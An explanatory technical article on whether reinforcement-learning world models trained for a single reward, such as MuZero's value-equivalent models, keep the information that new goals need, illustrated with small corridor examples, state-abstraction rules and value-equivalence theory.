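# Whether world models trained for one reward retain information that other goals need

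## World models, rewards and three meanings of "retain"

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment, or chosen quantities in it, will change under given actions. An agent can use one to compare courses of action before taking any of them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, researchers train world models in several ways, which differ in how much of the environment the model must represent. Some methods train the model to reproduce everything the agent observes, while others train it to predict only future rewards and quantities computed from them.

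A reward-only model can be smaller and also better for the reward in question. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, explains why under the heading "objective mismatch". A model with limited capacity that has to predict whole images may use that capacity on the background, which accounts for most of the pixel error, and leave too little for a small moving object on which the outcome depends. A model that only has to predict the score is not trained to reduce pixel error. But if someone later gives the agent a different goal, the new reward may depend on something that did not affect the old one, and the model may hold no information about it.

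Researchers disagree about how serious that problem is. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, argues that world models separate how the environment behaves from the agent's goals, so an agent can take up new goals without relearning how the environment behaves. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, which is that two environments with different rules can have the same values and best policies for one reward (the value equivalence problem), in which case success at that reward cannot show which rules are the true ones.

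There is evidence that training on reward alone teaches an agent something about its environment. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined an agent trained only on reward in Crafter, a survival game. It changed one feature of a game state at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. The estimates reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effect of food and water on health. But these all affect how much reward the agent can expect, so the result doesn't show whether the agent learned about the rest of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a stronger result, that an approximation of the environment's rules can be recovered from an agent's choices. However, the theorem applies to agents that are competent at many goals, and its error bound becomes trivial for agents that can only manage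 single-stage goals.

A third work, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), shows that an optimal policy for one reward contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the world, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions available in each. With three states and two actions, that is three bits, one for the preferred action in each state. So the policy contains some information about the world but not all of it, and the disagreement is about what it contains.

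### The basic terms, in a corridor

A small example from *Reinforcement Learning* introduces the vocabulary. Three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, form a column with an exit at each end. An agent moves up or down one cell at a time, and reaching either exit ends the episode.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here is the number of the cell. An action is a choice open to the agent, such as "down". The transition kernel is the environment's true rule for the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the corridor, "down" from cell 1 leads to cell 2 with probability 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go down". The reward function assigns a number to each step, which in this corridor is 1 for entering the lower exit and 0 otherwise.

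Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right)$$

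Under "always go down", cell 3 has value 1, cell 2 has value 0.9 and cell 1 has value 0.81. A Q-value is the same sum when the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. In cell 2, the Q-value of "down" is 0.9. The Q-value of "up" is 0.729, because the agent moves to cell 1, and that cell's value of 0.81 is multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9.

The Bellman update computes values one step at a time, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the best possible policy it takes the maximum over actions:

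$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \right)$$

Every value starts at zero. The first round of updates gives cell 3 its value of 1, the second gives cell 2 its 0.9, the third gives cell 1 its 0.81, and further rounds change nothing. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The update depends on the environment only through the reward $R$ and the average over next states. Research on reward-only world models starts from that average, because a model can get it right without getting the next states right.

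Suppose the corridor also has a lamp that is on at one step and off at the next. The full state is then the cell number and whether the lamp is lit. The values and Q-values for reaching the lower exit are the same whether the lamp is lit or dark, so a model can ignore the lamp and still predict them without error. A new goal is a new reward function in the same environment, so the transition kernel does not change. But if the new function gives a reward of 1 for standing in cell 3 while the lamp is lit, an agent whose model left out the lamp cannot tell when to arrive there.

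### The parts of a world model and the signals that train it

Most agents receive observations, such as camera images, rather than the state itself. These observations may be incomplete. One picture of a door, for example, could come from many places in a building. A modern world model therefore begins with an encoder, a network that turns the current observation, and often past ones, into an internal vector that summarises the situation, called the latent state. The second part, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Applying it repeatedly lets the model roll forward several steps without new observations. The third part is a set of prediction heads, small networks that predict quantities such as the next reward from the latent state.

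The information the latent state holds depends on what the heads and dynamics are trained to do. Training signals fall into three families, and many systems combine them.

Reconstruction is the most demanding. A decoder reproduces the observation from the latent state, and a reconstruction loss penalises its errors. The best-known example is the Dreamer series of agents. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes their latent state as a deterministic memory combined with a random component. During training, the model infers the random component from the current observation; during imagined rollouts, it has to predict that component from memory alone. DreamerV3 penalises errors in the reconstructed image and disagreement between the inferred and predicted components, and a further head predicts reward. If the corridor's lamp is in view, the decoder has to draw it lit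 or dark, whether or not the lamp affects the reward. This helps with later goals but wastes capacity on details that the present goal doesn't need.

Self-prediction drops the decoder. The model predicts its own next latent state, and the target is what the encoder produces when the next observation arrives. This loss has a degenerate solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, making every prediction perfect. Designers prevent this collapse by taking the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or by adding terms that force the entries of the latent vector to vary and to differ from one another. Even without collapse, self-prediction can leave information out. An encoder that records only the cell number and ignores the lamp can still predict its own next output without error. Two recent relatives of DreamerV3 replace reconstruction with targets of this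 general kind. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's embedding of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer aligns the latent state with the embedding of the current one.

The third family trains the model to predict rewards, values and policies. The reward is the number the environment returns at each step, the value is the discounted sum of future rewards, and the policy consists of the actions a planning procedure would select. The table below follows the classification in *Reinforcement Learning*, with Dreamer's reward head added.

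| System | What the model learns to predict | How the agent uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | observations, its own latent state, rewards | trains a policy on imagined sequences |
| TD-MPC | its own next latent state, rewards, values | compares candidate action sequences before each move |
| EfficientZero | rewards, values, policies, its own next latent state | tree search |
| MuZero | rewards, values, policies | tree search |

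MuZero is the purest case in the table, and the one on which the question of retained information bears most directly.

### MuZero step by step

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, could look ahead in a board game because its designers had given it the rules, whereas MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules from play. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a then-record score across 57 Atari video games. On Atari, earlier agents that planned with learned models had performed far worse than agents that did not plan.

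The model consists of three functions, which share one set of trained parameters $\theta$:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder, which maps past observations to the first latent state $s^0$. In Atari the input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and the output is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or 9,216 in all. In chess the designers lengthened the input history to 100 board positions so that the network could predict draws correctly, a small example of how the prediction target determines what input the encoder needs. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes any latent state and returns a value $v$ and a policy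 $\mathbf{p}$, which is a probability for each action.

Training works on stretches of stored play. The program picks a moment $t$ from a past game and encodes the observations up to that moment, once. It then unrolls the model for $K$ steps, feeding $g$ the actions that the agent really took at $t+1$, $t+2$ and so on. In the published experiments $K = 5$. The encoder gets no further observations along the way, so anything needed for the prediction at step 5 has to be in $s^0$ already or follow from the actions. At every step the program compares three predictions with three targets and adds up the errors:

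$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( L_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + L_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + L_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \pi_{t+k}) \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the reward $u$ that the environment paid. Board games pay nothing before the end, and there the designers left this term out. The value term compares $v$ with a target $z$. In board games $z$ is simply the final result. In Atari it is the discounted sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the discounted value that the agent's own search assigned to the position after them:

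$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}, \qquad n = 10$$

The policy term compares $\mathbf{p}$ with $\pi$, the action distribution that the search produced when the agent was actually in that position. The last term penalizes large parameters.

The loss has no term for observations or next states. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dynamics function therefore learns only from predicting future rewards, values and policies. All three targets depend on one reward function, since the value is a sum of its rewards and the search prefers actions by their estimated value. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough to reconstruct the observation, which greatly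 reduces what the model has to keep track of. In the corridor, $h$ could map "cell 2, lamp lit" and "cell 2, lamp dark" to the same vector without increasing the loss.

The general claim that world models can be reused needs a qualification. Oh counts MuZero among the explicit world models, and describes such models as learning how latent states evolve independently of any particular objective. That description fits a model that learns from observations, but MuZero's latent dynamics are trained only for the one reward. They might still capture the rest of the environment, since the loss does not prevent this and the latent state's 9,216 numbers leave plenty of room, but it would take an experiment to show that they do.

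Hamrick and colleagues trained a variant of MuZero with an added reconstruction loss. The variant was slightly more accurate, but its behaviour did not change qualitatively. This is weak evidence about other goals, since a model can lack a great deal of information and still behave the same on the reward it was trained for.

The agent uses the model in Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from the present situation. Each node of the tree holds a latent state. For each action at a node, the search stores a visit count $N$, an average estimated return $Q$ and a prior probability $P$ from the policy head. These learned probabilities form the policy prior, which guides the search toward likely actions. Each simulation has three stages.

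1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest total of $Q$ and an exploration bonus, roughly $1.25 \cdot P(s,a)\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_b N(s,b)}\,/\,(1+N(s,a))$, until it reaches an action that it has not tried. (In the full formula the factor 1.25 grows slowly with the number of visits; after 800 it is still below 1.3.)
2. Expansion. The search applies $g$ once to get a reward and a new latent state, and $f$ once to get that state's value and policy. It adds the new node to the tree.
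3. Backup. Going back along the path, the search adds up the predicted rewards and the discounted value of the new node, and averages the total into $Q$ for every action on the way. This is the logic of the Bellman update, with the model's predictions standing in for the environment.

For example, suppose the prior gives "down" 0.8 and "up" 0.2, and the search has tried "down" eight times and "up" once. The bonuses are then about 0.33 for "down" and 0.38 for "up", so if the two $Q$ estimates are equal, the search tries "up" next. The search may go a long time without trying an action with a very small prior, and the model may get little practice at predicting that action's consequences.

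MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It samples an action with probabilities based on the visit counts at the root, and stores those counts as the policy target $\pi$ for later training. The search improves on the raw policy head, and the head is trained to match the search, so the next search starts from a better policy. The search doesn't check the model against the environment inside the tree. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, and the search can continue past the end of a game. The search uses a latent state only through the rewards, values and policies that the model derives from it.

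### Present, readable, usable

When someone asks whether a model like this "retains" the lamp, there are three different things they might mean.

Information about the lamp is present if the latent state determines whether the lamp is lit. To show that it is absent, one must find situations that differ only in the lamp but receive the same latent state. This condition for presence is easy to meet, because even an untrained encoder that outputs thousands of decimal numbers will usually give two different images at least slightly different vectors.

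The lamp is readable if a simple probe, a small predictor fitted to a frozen network's internal state, can recover it. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, uses probes that take a weighted sum of the latent entries. He counts a variable only if its score beats those of two baseline models by a set margin, one trained on reconstruction alone and the other on shuffled targets. Vakalis points out that missing this margin does not show that the latent state contains no information about the variable.

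A latent state can contain information that a particular kind of probe cannot read. Suppose the corridor also has a fan, and the fan and the lamp are each on half the time, independently of each other. One entry of the latent state is 1 when the fan is on and 0 otherwise. A second entry is 1 when the fan and the lamp are both on or both off, and 0 otherwise. Together the two entries determine the lamp's state, because the lamp is on exactly when they are equal. But neither entry, nor any weighted sum of the two, is correlated with the lamp, so a linear probe fitted by least squares can do no better than predict one half in every case. (With a cut-off added, a weighted sum can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but never all four.) A probe with one hidden layer could learn the rule and recover the lamp's state perfectly, so any claim that information is readable needs to specify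 the kind of probe.

The lamp is usable if a planner or a new reward predictor succeeds with it. This depends on the dynamics as well as the encoder. Vakalis separates the formation of a state from its propagation, and notes that a state can contain a variable and still advance it incorrectly. Suppose the encoder records the lamp in one entry, and the latent dynamics copy that entry forward unchanged at each step. A probe on freshly encoded states scores perfectly, but the real lamp changes at every step, so the entry is always wrong after one imagined step. Suppose the new goal is to stand in cell 3 while the lamp is lit, and the agent starts in cell 2 with the lamp dark. One step down would bring it to cell 3 just as the lamp comes on. The model predicts that the lamp will still be dark, so the planner predicts no reward for that step. The old goal of reaching the exit would never expose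 this error, because no reward or value for that goal depends on the lamp.

Whether information is usable also depends on the component that uses it. A new reward predictor that can only compute weighted sums would fail on the fan-and-lamp code above, but a more flexible one could learn it, given enough examples of the new reward. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) separately tests several ways of using the latent vector in TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and a third model, LeWM. It fits linear and nonlinear probes for positions and velocities in simple control tasks, then compares planning with a cost computed on the latent vector against planning with a cost computed on the physical state decoded from it. The decoder helps the second planner by undoing whatever code the model has adopted, while the first planner relies on the latent vector's geometry.

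## What one reward requires a model to preserve

A model trained on one reward needs to distinguish two situations only if the difference matters for that reward. Researchers formalized this idea in several ways well before MuZero. A state abstraction is a rule that treats several environment states as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the rules then in use into a single framework. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of an environment, consisting of its states, actions, transition kernel, reward function and discount factor.) The stricter the rule, the fewer states it merges and the more information about the environment it keeps.

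### State abstractions from strict to loose

A second corridor, with a lamp that the agent controls, shows what each rule keeps. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The lamp is on or off, so there are ten states. The agent can move left, move right or toggle the lamp, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the middle cell pays 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else pays. The lamp affects neither movement nor reward, so the optimal Q-values depend only on the cell. With a discount factor of 0.9 they are:

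| Cell | Left | Right | Toggle | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 (end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The strictest rule is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a class only if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

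$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(C \mid s,a) = p(C \mid s',a)$$

Here $p(C \mid s,a)$ is the total probability that the next state belongs to $C$. Each action must give the same reward in both states and lead to each class with the same probability, but it can lead to different states within a class. Li and colleagues call this condition model-irrelevance, and *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) points out that it is the same as bisimulation. In that paper's example of a room with dirty dishes, a bisimulation can record where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

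The lamp in the corridor affects neither the reward nor movement between cells, so bisimulation drops it and leaves five classes, one for each cell. It can't merge these any further, even though the corridor is symmetrical, because the same action has different results in mirror-image cells. Moving right earns the reward in cell 2 but not in cell 4, and it leads from cell 1 to cell 2 but from cell 5 into the wall.

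A looser rule merges two states if every action has the same optimal Q-value in both. (Li and colleagues place another rule between this one and bisimulation, which preserves the Q-values of all policies.) No two rows of the table agree, so the looser rule also leaves five classes, but that is specific to this corridor. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bisimulation generally produces finer classes because it requires rewards and transitions to match, whereas the looser rule requires only matching values.

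With a small change to the corridor, equality of Q-values and bisimulation give different classes. Suppose lighting the lamp opened a passage, so that "left" from cell 2 led to cell 5 when the lamp was lit and to cell 1 when it was dark. Cells 1 and 5 are both worth 0.9, so no Q-value changes, and equality of Q-values still gives five classes. Bisimulation now needs seven, because where the agent can go from cell 2 depends on the lamp. It has to split cell 2 into lit and dark states, and cell 1 as well, because cell 1 leads to cell 2.

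Two more rules depend only on the best action in each cell. If cells in a class must share both the optimal action and its value, the original corridor again has five classes. If they must share only the optimal action, there are three: cells 1 and 2, where the agent should go right; cells 4 and 5, where it should go left; and the end cell. Keeping only the optimal value also gives three classes, but different ones: cells 1 and 5, cells 2 and 4, and the end cell. The class containing cells 2 and 4 specifies that the reward is one step away, but not in which direction.

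Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that four of the five rules in Li's framework are safe for planning. If the agent builds a smaller model out of the classes these rules produce and plans in it, the resulting policy is optimal in the real environment. The exception is the rule that keeps only the optimal action. It can merge a valuable state with a worthless one because the same action is best in both, and the agent then can't tell, when planning an earlier step, that going to the valuable state is better.

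### Which new goals each abstraction supports

All of these guarantees concern the reward used to derive the abstraction. Suppose the agent later gets one of two new goals in the original corridor. "Reach cell 5" gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 5, and "lamp on" gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the lamp lit. The transition kernel stays the same, so entering the middle cell still ends the episode. An abstraction supports a new goal if the class of the current state is enough to predict the new reward and the next class.

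| States merged if they agree on | Classes of cells | "Reach cell 5" | "Lamp on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions between classes | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5 | yes | no |
| optimal Q-values | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5 | yes, but not with the passage | no |
| optimal action and its value | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5 | yes, but not with the passage | no |
| optimal action | 1 and 2; 3; 4 and 5 | no | no |
| optimal value | 1 and 5; 2 and 4; 3 | no | no |

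No rule supports the goal "lamp on", because every rule discards the lamp's state. But bisimulation supports every new goal that depends only on the cell. The current class and the action already determine the probability of each next class, so if the new reward is the same throughout each class, the same classes form a bisimulation for the new reward.

Equality of Q-values doesn't guarantee this, as the corridor with the passage shows. From cell 2 with the lamp dark, the agent reaches cell 5 by toggling the lamp and then going left. An agent that knows only its cell can't follow that plan. If its rule for cell 2 is "toggle", it will toggle forever, and if its rule is "left", it will arrive in cell 1 with the lamp still dark. The abstraction kept the cell, which is all the new reward depends on, but lost the variable that controls how the agent gets to cell 5.

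An agent can also behave well while predicting reward badly. In the original corridor, always moving right earns all the available reward for "reach cell 5" from any starting point, since no agent can get past the middle from cells 1 and 2. An agent with only three classes might do well at this goal while badly mispredicting its reward. The agent whose classes keep only the optimal action would do badly at "stay in cell 4", because it has to choose one action for cells 4 and 5 together. "Left" ends the episode from cell 4, and "toggle" leaves the agent in cell 5 if it started there.

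One remedy is to derive the abstraction from several tasks. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a number of source tasks and keeps every variable that the chosen abstraction needs in at least one of them. Their example world is a grid with a colour and a counter. An abstraction that groups states with equal Q-values keeps the two coordinates and the colour, because the cost of one action depends on the colour. An abstraction that preserves only the optimal action and its value needs just the coordinates. Planning with the remaining variables is optimal in a new task if there are many source tasks. If there are few, or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may have discarded a variable that the new task needs. In the corridor example, even a hundred source tasks would not preserve the lamp if they were all about reaching cells.

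### Value equivalence

An abstraction settles which states a model may merge. A model that merges nothing can still be wrong about where actions lead, and a second line of theory asks how wrong it may be. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from what a planner does with a model, which is to compute Bellman updates. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is

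$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

A learned model has its own reward function and transition kernel, and so its own update $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions. Two models are value equivalent for that choice if their updates always agree:

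$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Value equivalence is defined relative to a set of policies and a set of functions, so calling a model "value equivalent" without naming them is not very informative. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that match the environment or leave it unchanged. The true model always belongs to this set, and it is the only member when every policy and every function is included.

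However, if the model's rewards are already correct, adding a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ adds no constraint, since a model that averages the parts correctly also averages the sum correctly. Policies combine in a similar way, separately in each state, so the three policies "always left", "always right" and "always toggle" cover every policy in the corridor.

Grimm and colleagues then count how much freedom a model has left. For $m$ policies and $k$ functions, each set independent in the sense just described, the set of admissible transition kernels has dimension at most

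$$|S|\,\bigl(|S|\,|A| - mk\bigr)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The product $mk$ appears because each new function tests the model once under every policy. If the policies cover all actions, a single function constrains the predicted result of every action in every state.

The corridor has 30 pairs of a state and an action, counting the two end states as states in which every action leads nowhere. For each pair, the kernel lists ten probabilities that sum to 1, so nine are free, which makes 270 free dimensions. Requiring the model to give correct Bellman updates for one function, under all three actions and with the reward known, adds one equation for each pair and leaves 240 dimensions. The function must not be constant, since any model averages a constant correctly. Requiring correct updates for nine functions that are independent of one another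 and of the constant leaves no free dimensions. The general bound is looser than this direct count because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to 1. It gives 270 dimensions after one function and reaches zero only after ten.

The 240 dimensions include some very strange models. Suppose a model only has to handle the optimal value function correctly. Moving left from cell 1 really leaves the agent in cell 1, which is worth 0.9. A model that sends the agent through the wall to cell 5 passes the same test, because cell 5 is also worth 0.9. So does a model that sends the agent to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and to the end cell otherwise, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The model can have the lamp do anything. Requiring nonnegative probabilities rules out some of these options and leaves 130 dimensions. For example, moving right from cell 2 leads to a value of 0, the lowest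 of any state, so the model has to send the agent to an end state with certainty.

A planner that uses any of these models will still plan perfectly for the original goal. The optimal value function solves the real environment's Bellman equation. If a model gives the same updates for that function as the environment does under every action, the function also solves the model's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the model's optimal values and best actions are the same as the environment's. But when the goal is to reach cell 5 from cell 1, a planner that uses the model with the porous wall will walk into the wall forever.

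### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

The original definition leaves the designer to choose the functions as well as the policies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that the policies alone can be enough, because repeated Bellman updates for a policy lead to its value function from any starting function. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Equivalently, for each policy, one Bellman update in the model leaves its true value function unchanged. The model's updates have to be correct only for each policy paired with its own value function, which is a much weaker requirement than being correct for every policy paired with every function.

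Even when a model must give the right values for every policy, several different models can meet the requirement. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this in Four Rooms, a grid of 68 cells with a reward in one corner, where each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. They trained 120 randomly initialised models to match the environment after various numbers of Bellman updates. As the number of updates rose, the trained models differed more from one another. They also sampled paths from one proper value equivalent model and found many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors cancel out, so the model still has the right values for every policy.

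Such a model is still good enough for planning. If it is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which pick one definite action in each state, then its optimal policy is also optimal in the environment. Without further information about the environment or agent, no larger class of value-equivalent models has this guarantee. If the designer leaves out even one deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it.

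Grimm and colleagues also prove that proper value equivalence does not require a model to capture superfluous variables. Suppose a state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in the set depends only on $x$. Then a model may give $y$ any dynamics. Their example of $y$ is the background of an image. Whether the lamp also qualifies depends on the set of policies, because the value of some policies depends on the lamp. For example, the policy "in cell 2, go right if the lamp is lit, otherwise toggle it" has a value in cell 2 of 1 with the lamp lit and 0.9 with the lamp dark. A model in which toggling does nothing would make the second value 0, because the agent would toggle for ever. So if the set includes policies that respond to the lamp, the model has to capture some of the lamp's dynamics correctly, even though the reward never depends on the lamp. An agent trained to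 reach the middle cell has no reason to follow such a policy.

The theory connects to MuZero through a simplified version of MuZero's loss. Grimm and colleagues drop the policy term, measure errors in rewards and values by their squares, and assume that the values from the tree search equal those from the value head. For a model unrolled $K$ steps from state $s_t$, the simplified loss is

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl(V_{t+k} - v(z_t^k)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z_t^k)\bigr)^2$$

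where $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ imagined steps, $V$ is the value target and $\tilde r$ the predicted reward. The proof has two halves. The first replaces individual samples with averages, which can only lower a squared error, and so gives a lower limit on the loss. The second shows that if these average errors are small, the model's updates for the agent's current policy must be nearly right. This half needs an assumption that the largest error in the value function is at most a fixed multiple of its typical error. Together they give, for some constant $C$,

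$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(S_t)\right] \;\ge\; \bigl\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K} v_\pi \bigr\rVert^2$$

When training lowers the simplified loss, it also lowers an upper bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence. But this result covers only the policy $\pi$ that the agent is following, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies.

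In the corridor, the value function of the policy "go to the middle" constrains only the action that the policy takes in each state. This gives ten equations, which leave 260 of the model's 270 dimensions unconstrained. A model can satisfy all ten and still predict that toggling the lamp in cell 1 moves the agent to cell 2. Toggling and going right then both have a predicted value of 0.9, and a planner that breaks the tie in favor of toggling will stay in cell 1, switching the lamp on and off, and fail even on the original reward.

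MuZero's full loss constrains the model more than this, because its search tries other actions and its replayed games come from older policies. Grimm and colleagues tested whether more policies help. They stored past versions of the policy with their value functions and added a loss that required the model to be accurate for those too. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. They used a version of MuZero without stored games, so the gain might be smaller in a system that already trains on old play. Since all the past policies pursued the same reward, the experiment can't show whether the extra constraints would have helped with a different one.

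### The case for discarding information

The best argument for training a model this way is objective mismatch, the risk that a model uses its limited capacity on details irrelevant to the reward. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that this method can fail to pick an exactly value-equivalent model even when one is available.

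The example has three states. Entering state 1 gives a reward of 1, and every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. The model has only one adjustable number for each action, and it must give states 1 and 3 the same probability. The table shows the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3.

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
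|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best action is $a$, which returns to state 1 most often. The maximum-likelihood model gets the probability of state 2 exactly right for both actions, but its error elsewhere makes $b$ look better. The model trained for value equivalence can't be exact here either, but it matches the probability of state 1 as closely as it can, and planning with it selects $a$.

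The value-equivalent model fails on the same table if the goal changes so that only entering state 2 gives a reward of 1. The best action is again $a$, which reaches state 2 with probability 0.4, against 0.2 for $b$. The maximum-likelihood model now chooses correctly, but the value-equivalent model predicts that $a$ never leads to state 2, so it chooses $b$. Neither model is better in general. Value equivalence shifted the model's error to where it did not affect values under the first reward, but it does affect them under the second.

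Grimm and colleagues tested the capacity argument in three environments: Four Rooms, a game of catching a falling ball with 250 states, and cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. They collected data with random actions, trained one model by each method, derived a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment. In the two smaller environments, they limited capacity by forcing every transition to pass through a small number of intermediate groups of states. In cart-pole, they similarly restricted the layers of a neural network. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the tests that used true value functions, the advantage was greatest when capacity was tightest. These are small problems, and they tested each model only on the reward it was built for. The results support discarding information when the goal is fixed and the model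 is too small, but provide no evidence about other goals.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the argument further. They consider an environment so complex that the agent can't learn even an exactly value-equivalent model, and ask how little information it could manage with. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, provides the tools. They define the distortion $d$ between the true environment $\mathcal{M}^\star$ and a simplified one $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}$ as the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over a chosen set of policies and functions. The rate is then

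$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \inf_{\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(\mathcal{M}^\star,\widetilde{\mathcal{M}})] \le D} \mathbb{I}\bigl(\mathcal{M}^\star; \widetilde{\mathcal{M}}\bigr)$$

which is the smallest amount of information about the true environment that keeps the expected distortion within $D$. At $D = 0$ this is ordinary value equivalence, and a larger $D$ permits a cruder model. *Deciding What to Model* (2022), a longer treatment, uses the same function. In the proposed algorithm the agent draws a plausible environment from its current beliefs before each episode, compresses it to the permitted distortion, and acts on the best policy for the compressed version.

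Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an agent that acts in many small environments at once, where the rewards in the $n$th are at most $1/n$. An agent that tries to learn the true model will keep studying all of them. The agent they propose would learn the first few and ignore the rest, because errors in the rest hardly affect its total reward. This is more efficient as long as the rewards stay the same, but if a new goal gave reward only in the hundredth environment, the agent would have learned nothing about that environment. They leave a practical version of the algorithm to future work, so their argument is about what would be efficient and doesn't provide evidence about trained systems.

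### One value function or a rich set of functions

A value-equivalent model is a poor model of the environment when it only has to match one value function, and even more so when it only has to match one policy. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces* gives an extreme case, a method that merges states according to how often a given policy visits them. If the policy always moves right along an endless chain of states, the method can collapse the whole task into a single state. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the milder point that an abstraction that only has to predict one policy's returns should be far coarser than a bisimulation.

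Value equivalence over a richer set of functions constrains the model more. Suppose the set contains five functions, one for each cell, each equal to 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. To get the average of such a function right, a model has to predict the probability of reaching that cell. Only four of the five are independent of the constant, so 150 dimensions remain, and all of them concern the lamp. The model with the porous wall is no longer admissible. Now add a sixth function that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. Because every action in this corridor has a deterministic outcome, correct averages for these six functions, along with the rule that probabilities can't be negative, determine the whole transition kernel. A planner could then use the model for any new reward, once it knew what the reward was.

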